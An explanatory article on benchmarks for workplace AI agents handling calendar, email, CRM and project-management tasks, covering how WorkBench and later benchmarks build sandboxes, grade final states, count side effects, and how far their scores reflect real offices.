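# Benchmarks for workplace AI agents: calendar, email, CRM and project-management tasks, and the gap to real workplaces

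## What a workplace agent benchmark is

A workplace agent benchmark tests whether an AI system can do office work, such as booking a meeting, answering an email, handing a customer over to another salesperson, or updating a project board. The test runs in a simulated copy of office software, and a program usually scores the result. Researchers and companies use these benchmarks to compare systems and, with less certainty, to judge whether a system could do the same work in a real office.

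### Agents, tools, harnesses and sandboxes

The system under test is an *agent*, a language model that carries out requests by taking actions through software. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can summarise an email but cannot send a reply. To act, it needs *tools*, which are functions such as `search_emails` or `create_event`. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and a surrounding program runs the function and returns the result as text. The model then chooses its next step.

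That surrounding program is the *harness*. It passes the model the task, runs its actions, returns the results and ends the run when the model gives its final answer or reaches a limit on steps. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of the field, define the agent as the model and the harness together. The AI company Anthropic takes the same view of testing: according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating both at once. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that runs the tasks and grades them.)

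The harness can change a score by itself. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used a harness that required the model to write the keyword ACTION before every tool call. GPT-4 sometimes left the keyword out, so the harness did nothing and the task failed. When the researchers allowed up to five retries, its score rose from 43% to 49%.

A *sandbox* is a simulated copy of the office systems and their data in which the agent works. It returns to the same starting state before each task. Styles and colleagues decided against live services such as Gmail because those require a login and their contents change, so the correct answer to a task would change too. A sandbox also prevents emails sent to the wrong person from reaching anyone real.

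### What the office systems hold

Customer relationship management (CRM) software is a company's shared record of its customers and potential customers. It holds their contact details, the employee who looks after them, the date of the last conversation, and how close they are to buying. In WorkBench, a customer has one of five statuses (Lead, Qualified, Proposal, Won or Lost), and much of the CRM work consists of changing that status or assigning the customer to a different employee. Commercial CRMs are more complex. Salesforce, a widely used one, stores data in "objects", which *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of CRM work, compares to database tables with relationships, metadata and screen elements attached.

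Project-management software tracks who is doing what, and by when. It usually displays tasks on a board with columns such as Backlog, In Progress, In Review and Completed. Each task is a card with a name, an owner and a due date, and the team moves it between columns as the work progresses.

### Inside WorkBench

WorkBench simulates these systems for one invented company. It has five databases, each a plain table, and 26 tools for reading and changing them.

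| Database | Records | What one record holds | Tools | A typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 300 events | name, participant's email address, start time, duration | 5 | cancel the next meeting with a colleague |
| Email | 500 messages | sender or recipient, subject, time, body | 6 | forward the latest message on a subject |
| CRM | 200 customers | contact details, assigned employee, status, product interest, last contact, follow-up date, notes | 4 | give one employee's leads to another |
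| Project management | 300 tasks | name, assigned employee, due date, list, board | 5 | move a colleague's tasks from review to completed |
| Website analytics | 500 visits | date, pages viewed, length of visit, traffic source, whether the visitor engaged | 6 | plot total visits between two dates |

The agent can also look up a colleague's email address by name in a company directory. Every tool comes with a short description of its inputs, output and limits. The calendar search, for example, returns at most five events, so an agent that needs to find twenty must search several times over different periods and combine the results.

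The 690 tasks come from 69 templates. A template is a request with a blank in it, such as "Cancel all future meetings with {name}", and a script fills the blank in different ways to produce ten tasks. Each template has three wordings. Another wording of this one says that a colleague is leaving the company and then asks the agent to clear the calendar. For each template, the researchers also wrote a function that uses the starting data to work out what the databases should contain after the task is done correctly. The function computes the answer for each version of the request, so nobody has to grade the results by hand.

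Some tasks stay within one application and others cross several. One of the harder ones requires the agent to check whether page views fell by more than 10% in the past week. If they did, it must book a 30-minute meeting with Sam at the earliest free time tomorrow; if not, it must send an email saying that traffic was stable. Tasks take up to 12 actions, but 122 of them call for no change at all, usually because the request depends on a condition that is false. For example, the user wants a catch-up with Akira if the two haven't met in the last seven days, but they have. In 2024, GPT-4 got 75% of these 122 tasks right, compared with 36% of the tasks that needed at least one action and 18% of those that needed two or more.

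### One request from start to finish

For the request "Cancel my next meeting with Nadia", the harness gives the model a prompt containing the current date and time in the sandbox (midnight at the start of Thursday, 30 November 2023), a rule that meetings must fall between 9am and 6pm, descriptions of all the tools, and the request.

A sensible first step is to call `search_events` with "nadia" as the search term and the current time as the earliest time. Without the time, which is easy to forget, the search can return past meetings. The harness runs the search and returns up to five matching events, each with its ID, name, participant, start time and duration. The agent has to compare the start times and choose the earliest. In this task that is event 00000035, so the agent calls `delete_event` with that ID. The sandbox removes the row, the tool returns a confirmation, and the agent tells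 the user that the meeting is cancelled.

The answer key for this task is the starting data with one row missing from the calendar. After the agent finishes, the grading program compares all five databases with this key. If they match, the task counts as complete, whatever steps the agent took. This method is called *final-state grading*, and it ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic explains the reason with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

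A failed run may or may not make unwanted changes, and the difference matters a good deal in an office. In one WorkBench example, the date was Monday, 20 November, and the user asked the agent to cancel all of their meetings on Tuesday. The agent searched for meetings on Tuesday of the following week, 28 November, found none, and stopped. The task failed because the agent should have cancelled a meeting on 21 November, but the calendar was unchanged. The user would be annoyed but could ask again.

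GPT-4's attempt at the Nadia task did more harm. It deleted event 00000196 instead of 00000035, so the meeting the user wanted to drop was still there and another was gone. Styles and colleagues call this a *side effect*, meaning a change to the data that the task did not call for. Under their rule, an agent that deleted both meetings would also fail, because the final data would still differ from the answer key.

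Some side effects are harder to undo than a lost calendar entry. When asked to forward an email about next week's staff roster to Fatima, GPT-4 made up an address instead of looking hers up. It used fatima@example.com, which followed the pattern of the sample addresses in the tool descriptions, when the correct address was fatima.khan@atlas.com. Outside a sandbox, this would have sent the roster to someone outside the company.

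WorkBench therefore produces two main numbers. The *completion rate*, which the 2024 paper calls accuracy, is the share of tasks whose final data is fully correct. The *side-effect rate* is the share in which the agent made an unwanted change. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), a rerun of the benchmark by two of its original authors, gives GPT-4's 2024 results as 43% of tasks completed and 26% with side effects. In the remaining 31%, the agent failed the task but made no unwanted changes.

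### Why office work has its own tests

Most AI benchmarks that came before WorkBench don't test workplace tasks. In a question-answering test, the system only returns an answer, so a mistake doesn't change anything in its environment. Coding tests do require action, and software often comes with tests that can check the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the agent a reported problem from a public code repository and then runs the project's test suite. The fix passes if the failing tests now succeed and no others break. Calendars don't come with test suites, so the designers of an office benchmark have to build their own checks.

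Web-browsing benchmarks are the most similar to workplace benchmarks. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on simulated websites, and for some tasks the benchmark checks the underlying data to confirm, for example, that the agent placed an order. Styles and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say that WorkBench also checks for unintended changes beyond what was requested and uses workplace tasks. Two years later, Styles and Miller still described most agent benchmarks as measuring something "adjacent" to updating records, handling email and scheduling meetings.

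Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, sorted tasks from 43 agent benchmarks into the categories that the US government uses to describe occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, and most of those tasks are programming. They estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, yet these fields account for only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. A language model did the sorting, and on a sample of 90 examples its labels and those of two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time, an error rate too low to explain these gaps.

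Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, since researchers favour tasks that are easy to state and check. WorkBench tests a wider range of work but has a similar bias, because it includes only requests with a single, unambiguous correct outcome. Such requests are much better suited to testing whether an agent can cancel a meeting than whether it can judge if the meeting is worth holding.

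The remaining question is *validity*, the degree to which a score supports the claim people want to make from it, which here is that the agent can do the work in a real workplace. Styles and colleagues raised this question about their own benchmark in 2024. Their sandbox is small and tidy, while a real inbox may hold tens of thousands of emails, many of them spam. Their requests are *single-turn*, meaning that the user sends one complete message and the agent hears nothing more from anyone. They also had no *human baseline*, a measurement of how well people do on the same tasks. They pointed out that people would use a graphical interface, so people's scores would partly reflect the quality of that interface. These limits mattered less when agents failed most of the tasks, but the best completion rate has risen from 43% in 2024 to 98% in June 2026, and a score that high makes it tempting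 to conclude that the agent is ready for the office.

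## Choosing which applications and tasks to cover

A benchmark's completion rate is an average over the tasks its designers chose, so it is only as informative as that mix of tasks. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of WorkBench's tasks overall, but 65% of the calendar tasks and 23% of the CRM tasks. A company that wanted an agent to manage its customer records would have cared about the CRM score.

| Area of WorkBench | Templates | Tasks | GPT-4's completion rate | GPT-4's side-effect rate |
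|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 11 | 110 | 65% | 22% |
| Email | 9 | 90 | 48% | 6% |
| CRM | 8 | 80 | 23% | 6% |
| Project management | 8 | 80 | 39% | 4% |
| Website analytics | 12 | 120 | 39% | 54% |
| Several applications | 21 | 210 | 40% | 29% |

Styles and colleagues wrote the templates by hand and did not weight them by how often people do each kind of work. Website analytics has 50% more tasks than CRM, and most of the analytics tasks seem to be requests for a chart. GPT-4 often plotted the wrong time period, and the grader counted each wrong chart as a side effect, just like an email to the wrong person. With fewer chart tasks, GPT-4 would have had a lower side-effect rate and looked safer.

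### Calendar

A calendar test needs events with a start time, a length and participants, and tools to search for, create, move and cancel them. WorkBench has all of these, but each event record holds only one participant and has no field for a time zone or for repeating meetings. "The earliest free time tomorrow" therefore means the user's own free time. In a real office, the organiser also has to find a time that suits the other people invited, who may be in another country, and has to know whether "cancel the Monday meeting" means this Monday or every Monday.

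*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at ServiceNow, a company that sells business software. It has 1,150 tasks in eight areas, and its calendar alone has 37 tools. In one task, the user wants to plan a product launch. The agent has to check the Project Management calendar for 17 November 2025, between 9am and 6pm New York time, trying two-hour blocks in order from 9am. In the first completely free block, it must create a weekly meeting that occurs four times, with four named attendees, an email reminder an hour before and a pop-up 15 minutes before. It then has to create a second calendar for launch tasks, let a colleague called Bob edit it, and set up automatic notifications that last 37 days.

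Suppose the calendar is busy from 9 to 10 and free from 10 until 1. The correct series starts at 11, because the blocks start at 9, 11, 1 and 3. An agent that books 10 to 12 fails even though that slot is free. Even for this elaborate request, the agent looks at only one calendar and doesn't have to check whether the four attendees are free.

### Email

For email, the sandbox needs messages with senders, recipients, subjects, times and text, and tools to search, read, reply, forward, send and delete. WorkBench has all of these. In one of its tasks, the user says that Lena and Aisha both need the last email about a team-building retreat. The forwarding tool takes one address, so the correct outcome is two new outgoing messages, and an agent that forwards the email only to Lena fails.

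WorkBench's messages have no attachments, and no field links a reply to the message it answers. To reply to Kofi's latest email, the agent only has to find the most recent row with Kofi as the sender. In a real mailbox, Kofi's latest message may sit halfway up a thread that two other people have since continued, and the company may employ more than one Kofi. A benchmark that leaves these things out tests search and addressing, but not whether the agent can follow a conversation.

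The email tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym cover more of the mailbox's settings. In one, the user has several "send-as" addresses (extra addresses they can send from), one of which is unverified. The user thinks its signature may lack their phone number. The agent has to add the number if it is missing, verify the address, and prepare a draft to Bob so that the user can see how the signature looks. In the correct outcome, the signature contains the number once, the address is verified, one draft with the subject "Test Draft" exists, and the other addresses are unchanged. The user said there was no need to send the draft, so the agent should not send it.

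### CRM

A CRM test needs customer records with contact details, an owner, a deal stage, dates and a history of contact, and the agent must be able to filter, add, update and reassign them. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the right records. In one WorkBench task, the agent must reassign Lena's customers to Sofia if they are interested in training and their status is Qualified or Proposal, without changing any other field. Taylor Jackson, for example, stays with Lena because Taylor is interested in consulting and has a status of Lost. The agent fails the task if it moves Taylor or misses a customer who should move.

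Another request is to mark as Lost every customer who hasn't responded to a consulting proposal in five weeks. The date of last contact, the obvious field to use, may only reflect a voicemail that the customer never answered. WorkBench needs one correct answer, so its designers had to decide whether "hasn't responded" means no contact or no reply, and a sales manager might well mean the other.

Real customer databases also contain duplicates, such as two entries for one company or two people with the same name, and WorkBench has no tools for merging or deleting customers. The closest case in these benchmarks comes from the IT support tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym. In one task, Kenji Tanaka, who works for Acme, has fixed a VPN failure and wants to write a help article and link it to the incident, INC0000004. Another organisation, TechCorp, has an incident with the same number, and the lookup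 tool returns that one first. Its description, status and assigned employee don't match the request, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it and linked the article to TechCorp's incident. It should have searched again using the status and Kenji's name. The same mistake in a CRM would put the notes of a sales call on someone else's record.

### Project management

Project-management tasks need cards with an owner, a due date and a column, and tools to create, move, reassign and delete them. WorkBench includes the request "Give all the overdue tasks that fatima hasn't started to santiago." The agent has to work out that "hasn't started" means the Backlog column and that "overdue" depends on the date in the sandbox. On 30 November 2023, Fatima has a Backlog card for optimising a database query that was due on 28 November. The agent should reassign that card to Santiago without changing its column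 or due date, and leave Fatima any overdue cards she has started.

Names have to match exactly. When GPT-4 tried to add a card to the "Front End" board, the tool replied that the board was called "Front end", and GPT-4 corrected itself. Final-state grading doesn't penalize the failed first attempt because it changed nothing.

Cards on the WorkBench board are not linked to each other. If someone else's release had to wait for Fatima's query work, a good project manager would check whether Santiago had time for that work, and would warn the release's owner or move the release date. To test this part of the job, a benchmark needs dependencies between tasks and some measure of each person's workload.

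### Requests that cross applications

Office work often starts in one application and ends in another. In a typical WorkBench example, the user thinks Carlos may have overdue tasks. The agent must check the project board and send him one email, which should ask for an update if he has overdue tasks and briefly praise him if he doesn't.

A harder example in EnterpriseOps-Gym combines customer service with the calendar. The agent looks up a product by its serial number and checks whether the warranty runs beyond 2025. If so, it logs a customer contact under the right account and books a "Warranty Discussion" for 10am on 25 January 2026, with the product's name as the description. The user wants the meeting in their default time zone, which the agent has to find in the calendar settings. If the warranty ends earlier, the agent should change nothing.

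The evidence is mixed on whether tasks that cross applications are harder. GPT-4 did only slightly worse on WorkBench's cross-application tasks, completing 40% of them and 43% of the others. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the best result was 30.7% for cross-application tasks and about 52% for email, but only 28.5% for IT support, which is a single area.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027) argue that a broad workplace score mixes an agent's skill within a business function with its ability to handle the extra work of coordinating between functions, so a low score could reflect weakness in either. They tried to avoid this in *OfficePrism* by keeping every task inside one function. The benchmark has 420 tasks in Chinese across seven functions, one of which is project work.

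Even within one function, the agent often has to use one result to find the next. In one IT task, it must find the head of the design department, find that person's main email account, and switch on an out-of-office message. Liu and colleagues sorted their tasks into three levels: single direct requests, chains of dependent steps like this one, and tasks that combine several complications such as filtering and conditions. Across 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface, the median pass rate was 83.8% at the first level, 71.8% at the second and 56.6% at the third. Malay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in EnterpriseOps-Gym, where proprietary models averaged about 35% on tasks that took an expert four steps and under 20% on tasks that took 16. The length of a task and the number of dependent steps may therefore explain much of the difficulty that people attribute to crossing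 applications. To measure how much difficulty crossing adds, a designer would need to compare single-application and cross-application tasks of equal length.

Covering more applications also gives the agent more tools to choose from. GPT-4 completed 49% of WorkBench tasks with only the tools for the relevant applications, and 43% with all 26 tools. Extra tools seem to have become less of a problem. When Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 15 extra tools, chosen to look relevant, its completion rate didn't fall. However, in their standard set-up the agent receives only the tools it needs, out of 512, so the main scores don't measure whether it can find them.

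### Requests governed by company policy

WorkBench has only one company rule, about meeting hours. Real employees work under many more, covering who may approve what, which records they may see, and what must happen before a case can close. EnterpriseOps-Gym puts such rules in the agent's instructions, and some of them are several pages long.

In one customer service task, the user asks the agent to link a relevant help article to a case about a NetApp storage product and assign the case to Joanne Simpson in a new "Case Management" group. The other requirements come from the policy. Agents may link only published articles, and the only suitable one is retired, so the agent has to publish it again. It has to mark the link as "suggested" because it found the article through a search. Joanne must belong to the group before she can own the case. Finally, a case with a linked article must move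 to the "pending" state. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet, did everything except this last step, so it passed four of the five checks but failed the task.

I would not call every part of this answer key good office practice, and neither would many support managers.

Someone presumably had a reason to retire that article, and a careful employee would ask why before republishing it. The task instructions forbid the agent to ask, so the benchmark rewards it for following the written rule without the doubt a colleague might have.

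Malay and colleagues also gave the agents step-by-step plans that people had written for each task. With these plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.7% to 55.7% on customer service tasks and from 21.6% to 56.5% on HR tasks. The agents could mostly operate the software but were much worse at working out which steps a request and a set of rules required.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible because a tool is missing, a rule forbids the request, or something the task needs is unavailable. The correct outcome is to refuse and change nothing. GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting did best on these tasks, at 53.9%, but completed only 21.9% of tasks overall. With 30 tasks, the standard error is around nine points, so the ranking of models on them means very little. An agent can do well on such tasks by doing nothing, so a benchmark also needs tasks the agent can complete.

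*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) separates the two abilities. The Salesforce benchmark has 555 tasks in nine areas, and a program plays the customer. In 165 of the tasks, the grader also checks that the agent did not do something prohibited, such as use a forbidden tool or change a protected record. In one of these, a customer asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180. The agent must validate the transfer, find that the funds are insufficient, and tell the customer, who then says they meant $50. The correct outcome is a single transfer of $50, which leaves $130 in the account.

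Across 16 systems, the agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of the runs on these 165 tasks but completed the whole task in only 66.8%, compared with 82.1% on the other 390 tasks. In most of the failed runs on the restricted tasks, the agents broke no prohibition but didn't finish the permitted work. A benchmark that reported only rule violations would have missed these failures.

### What the main benchmarks cover

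| | WorkBench | EnterpriseOps-Gym | CRM-Agent-Bench | OfficePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by | Styles and colleagues | Malay and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| Tasks | 690 | 1,150 | 555 | 420 |
| Calendar | 110 tasks | Yes | Field-service appointments | No separate function |
| Email | 90 tasks | Yes | No separate area | Account settings, under IT |
| Customer records | 80 tasks | Customer service, no sales | 125 support tasks, 18 sales, 21 marketing | No |
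| Project management | 80 tasks | No | No | One of seven functions |
| Other areas | Website analytics | HR, IT support, team chat, file storage | Retail, payments, travel, IT support, onboarding, field service | Administration, finance, HR, IT, legal, procurement |
| Tasks across areas | 210 | Yes, usually two areas | No | No, by design |
| Company rules | Meeting hours | Written policies, 30 impossible tasks | 165 tasks with prohibitions | Rules for each function |
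| Origin of tasks | Authors' templates | Hired annotators and specialists | Reviewed applications and public examples | Written by a model, then curated by people |

WorkBench is the only benchmark in the table that covers all four applications, and it has the simplest version of each. Benchmark names can also be misleading. CRM-Agent-Bench, for example, has only 18 sales tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all of them, but 18 successes in 18 tasks is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 85%.

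Styles and colleagues named HR software as a gap in their own benchmark. An HR task in EnterpriseOps-Gym illustrates what it would add. An administrator says that James Hill's problem with the HR portal is solved and wants to wrap up the case. Before the case can close, the agent has to deactivate two open tasks and clear a pending approval. It also has to send Hill a feedback survey. Calendar requests rarely leave this many steps unstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed one of the task's three checks.

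The other gap they named is pure retrieval, meaning requests such as "find the email where Nadia gave the budget". These requests are common, but final-state grading can't score them. Reading an email changes no data, so the databases end up the same whether the agent finds the right email, finds the wrong one or does nothing. OfficePrism can include read-only tasks because it grades the agent's answer as well as the data. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the earlier CRM benchmarks, including CRMArena-Pro, have the opposite bias and mostly test whether the agent retrieves the right answer.

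### Where the tasks come from

Designers can write tasks from their own idea of office work, take them from records of what people do, or ask the people who do the work. WorkBench used the first method, which takes little effort and gave every task an answer key. But nobody outside the WorkBench team has confirmed that the requests are common, or that anyone would phrase them that way.

EnterpriseOps-Gym went some way towards involving the people who do the work. More than 160 contributors, including subject specialists for the technical areas, spent about four months on it, at a cost of around $100 per task, or roughly $115,000 for the whole set. But most contributors were aged 22 to 37, with degrees in engineering, computing or related subjects and experience of labelling data. This may explain why one request about launch meetings ends with technical instructions for a notification address,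 which few office managers would include.

The team also tried draft tasks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, and discarded the trivial ones. This makes the benchmark demanding, but it also means a model's score isn't the share of office work it can do. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models tested in early 2026, completed 37.4% of tasks, and newer models would probably do better.

Of the 555 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench, 62 come only from five applications that practitioners and specialists helped to develop and review, 273 come from a public collection of example agents that Salesforce publishes for developers, and 220 are in areas that draw on both. OfficePrism used a language model to write its tasks. The model received a set of rules, tools and up to ten records from each table, and wrote the request, a sequence of steps and the expected answer together. A program then ran the steps to check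 that they worked, and people reduced 852 candidates to 574, from which the final 420 came. Liu and colleagues say the result doesn't estimate how common different workplace activities are.

None of the four took its tasks from usage logs, the records that office software keeps of what people do. Logs could supply the missing frequencies, such as how many calendar changes involve several people or how often someone reassigns a whole list of customers. They would also preserve the clumsy wording of real requests. But logs contain private information, and they record actions without the reasons for them. A log may show that someone moved a meeting to Thursday, but the correct outcome may depend on a conversation in the corridor that the log doesn't include. Logs of requests to an existing agent are also biased, because people soon stop asking for things it does badly.

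Designers can learn the reasons behind the work from interviews. A sales manager can explain when a silent customer counts as lost, and which exceptions are missing from the written policy. But interviews are slow, the sample is small, and people tend to describe the procedure they are supposed to follow. The methods work best together, with logs used to set the proportions of tasks, interviews to settle what counts as correct, and templates to produce enough versions of each task. Whichever method designers choose, they should publish the proportions so that readers can reweight the scores to match a particular job.

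### How much a template is worth

WorkBench's 690 results also carry less information than results from 690 unrelated tasks would, because the ten tasks from one template resemble each other. For example, when ten tasks each ask the agent to cancel the next meeting with a different person, an agent that forgets to exclude past meetings may fail most of them.

The *design effect* measures the loss. If each template produces m tasks, and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then

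design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

A correlation of 0 means that the result on one task does not help predict the results on the others from its template, and a correlation of 1 means that all ten succeed or fail together. Nobody has published the correlation for WorkBench, so I assume 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective number of tasks is 690 / 5.5, or about 125.

This affects the *standard error*, which measures how much a score typically differs from the agent's true completion rate over a larger population of similar requests. For a completion rate p and n independent tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the completion rate is 90%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with 690 independent tasks and 2.7 with 125, so the usual 95% confidence interval widens from about 88–92% to about 85–95%.

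The 2024 results give some idea of whether a correlation of 0.5 within templates is reasonable. GPT-4 scored either 0% or 100% on 15 of the 69 templates. If the tasks were independent, each with a 43% chance of success, we would expect about 0.3 such templates. Styles and colleagues emphasise the other 54 templates, where results varied, as evidence that the tasks within a template are diverse. Both observations fit a correlation between 0 and 1. Under the beta-binomial model, a standard model for grouped results, 15 all-or-nothing templates imply a correlation of about 0.36. The effective sample would then be about 163 tasks, and the standard error at a 90% success rate would be 2.3 points. The correlation could differ for newer agents, whose few failures may cluster in a handful of templates.

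Producing more tasks from the same templates adds little. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed 69 / 0.5 = 138, however many tasks the script generates. Doubling the number of tasks per template would raise the effective sample size from 125 to only 131, while doubling the number of templates would raise it to 251. The same problem affects much larger benchmarks. By Malay and colleagues' count, CRMArena-Pro has 8,560 tasks from 19 templates. With the same assumed correlation, these would be equivalent to about 38 independent tasks, and the standard error at a score of 90% would be almost five points.

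## Filling the sandbox: size, noise, history and permissions

More templates would make WorkBench scores more precise, but the new tasks would still use the same small databases. Real inboxes are far larger, and their emails are often very long or full of errors, so Styles and colleagues warned that their results may overestimate what agents can do. Styles and Miller kept the databases the same size in 2026 and repeated the warning. They added that a real calendar has years of events, and called the new scores "an optimistic estimate" of how reliable agents would be in use.

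The sample records in Styles and colleagues' paper are short and tidy. In one email, Santiago tells Sam in two sentences that he has finished a prototype early and would like comments. A customer's notes have entries such as "Had a call" and "Saw the demo". Records that a task does not need are *noise*. In an inbox, noise includes spam, newsletters and old threads, and across a company it also includes drafts, superseded documents and misleading entries. Noise can cause mistakes in several ways, and a designer who knows which one matters can test for it without inventing 20,000 emails.

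### How extra records cause mistakes

As a mailbox grows, more messages match each search, but most WorkBench search tools, like its calendar search, return at most five results. Suppose 2% of messages match a search and the task needs all of them. In a mailbox of N emails, the agent then needs at least 0.02 × N / 5 searches.

| Emails in the inbox | Matching emails | Minimum number of searches |
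|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 80 |

The harness in the 2026 rerun stops an agent after 20 steps. At one search per step, the agent can easily cover the smallest inbox. In the middle one, searching would take all 20 steps, leaving none to act on the results. In the largest, the agent would run out of steps with three quarters of the matching emails unread, however well it reasoned.

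These are minimums, because when a search returns exactly five emails, the agent can't tell whether there is a sixth and has to search again over a different period. Strong models still sometimes skip this check. Styles and Miller describe a case in which a search returned five calendar events and the model assumed it had seen them all, although the tool's description states the limit.

The five-result cap is part of the search tool, so a designer can change it. Styles and Miller raised it to 200 for project-board searches because some tasks require the agent to give a card to whoever has the fewest tasks, and the agent had no way to list everyone's cards five at a time. With the same cap on email searches, the agent could collect 400 matches in two searches, but it would then have to read 400 emails.

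Reading emails uses up the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, which also has to hold the request, the tool descriptions and every result so far. In 2024, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 0% on WorkBench with all 26 tools because the tool descriptions alone didn't fit. Those descriptions now come to about 7,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, roughly four characters). At an assumed 300 tokens per email, 400 emails would take up 120,000 tokens, about 17 times as much as the tool descriptions. Leading models can hold that much text but may still fail to use a particular fact in it. A long thread in which every reply quotes the previous ones would be several times longer.

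Near-duplicate records cause a different kind of error, in which the agent quickly finds a record that looks right and has no reason to keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake in EnterpriseOps-Gym when it linked a help article to an incident that had the same number as the correct one but belonged to another organisation. The risk grows with the size of the database, because a company with 5,000 customers is more likely to have two called Alex Thomas than a company with 200.

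Old versions of a document are near-duplicates that used to be correct. A shared folder may contain a price list from March, a revised one from June, and a copy of the March list that somebody renamed "final" in July. An agent that relies on the file name or the date of the last change will quote the wrong price. To find the current price, it has to compare the contents or find the email that announced the new prices. A sandbox with only one copy of each document doesn't test whether an agent can do this.

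Employees of a real company can't see every record. A salesperson may have access to their own customers but not to a colleague's, and few people can open salary records. Permissions help the agent by leaving it fewer records to search. But if the user can't open the record the agent needs, the agent should report this or contact someone who has access. An agent with wider access than the user may also pass on information the user isn't allowed to see. WorkBench doesn't model these restrictions, so the agent can look up any customer and reassign them to anyone.

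### The same tasks with and without the rest of the company

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) gives agents the same tasks in two settings to measure how much the surrounding records matter. Hua and Lian built the company before writing the tasks, whereas most benchmark builders write a task and then supply the data it needs. They created a fictional company, PharmaCo, from historical records donated by a real pharmaceutical company, removing identifying details and rewriting the records. An agent's access depends on the date and on its "seat", meaning its job and the permissions that go with it. Some seats can open 775 files. In a second, smaller company built on the same rules, a quality employee can see an approval record only after its effective date.

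Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as an audit of a supplier change and an assessment of a product's shelf life. For every task, each expert picked the files an agent would need, as the builder of an ordinary benchmark would, but could not edit, rename or summarise them. Each selection contained 7 to 11 files. For the seats with 775 files, that was about 1% of what the employee could open.

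Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then each made eight attempts at each of the eight tasks, for a total of 192 runs. In four attempts the agent had everything the employee could see, in two it had the first expert's files, and in two it had the second's. Results were scored against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a good result, with 72 criteria across the eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol judged most of the criteria without knowing which setting a result came from, and human experts agreed with 93.8% of a sample of 240 scores.

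| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed once the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |
| Tool calls per run | 23.2 | 34.1 |

The pass rate was 8.7 points lower when agents had full access and had to find their own material than when they were given hand-picked files (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). Hua and Lian tested whether missed evidence could explain the gap. With full access, agents passed 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and about 23% when they hadn't. If they had found the evidence as often as the agents with hand-picked files did (90.4%), they would have passed about 78% of criteria (0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.23). That is slightly above the pass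 rate with hand-picked files, so the failure to find evidence accounts for the whole difference.

This result is encouraging because it suggests that reading a lot of irrelevant text may not confuse a model much. Earlier studies of long contexts did find such confusion, but they used artificial distractors. However, criteria whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to pass. In that case the 84.2% comes from an easier set of criteria than the 82.7%, and the difference in difficulty could hide some confusion.

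Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 also shrank, from 14.2 points with full access to 7.7 with the hand-picked files. Hua and Lian think that much of Opus's advantage comes from finding evidence, which the hand-picked files make unnecessary. A company that compared the two on a tidy benchmark would underestimate the difference. The pattern is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hand-picked files increased the share of evidence it found by 22.3 points, more than for either of the others, but its pass rate rose by only 6.9 points.

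In one of the eight tasks, which involved defending a validation study, the agents passed 78.7% of criteria with full access and 65.7% without it. They found the listed evidence equally often in both settings. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence, so some of what a benchmark builder sees as noise may be background that a good employee would use.

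The choice of expert also seemed to matter. When an agent switched from one expert's files to the other's, its pass rate on a task changed by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian compare this with the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents and recommend that benchmark builders test how much a score depends on who selected the material.

That figure probably overstates the effect. The two experts picked exactly the same files for three of the eight tasks, including the shelf-life assessment, which had the largest gap in pass rates (66.7% for one expert's files and 80% for the other's). Since the files were identical, that gap must come from chance differences between runs. Each expert's version of a task produced 54 results on average. If each result had an independent 77% chance of being a pass, two sets of 54 would differ by about 6.5 points on average even with identical files.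 This is only approximate because results from the same run aren't independent, but the experiment would need many more runs to separate the effect of the experts' choices from chance.

There is better evidence that hand-picking is risky. For one task, the second expert's original selection lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on. Hua and Lian caught this in a check before the runs, and the expert added the file. Without the check, the agents' failures on an impossible task would have looked like a lack of ability.

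The experiment covers eight tasks at one company, so the interval around the main result is wide. Most of the work is reading long documents, which gives only indirect evidence about finding an email among thousands, and 775 files is still a small collection. The pass rates count individual criteria, so they are not comparable with WorkBench's completion rates. Even at this scale, Hua and Lian put the cost at about $18,000, including some 110 hours of expert time.

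### Old versions, misleading records and access rules

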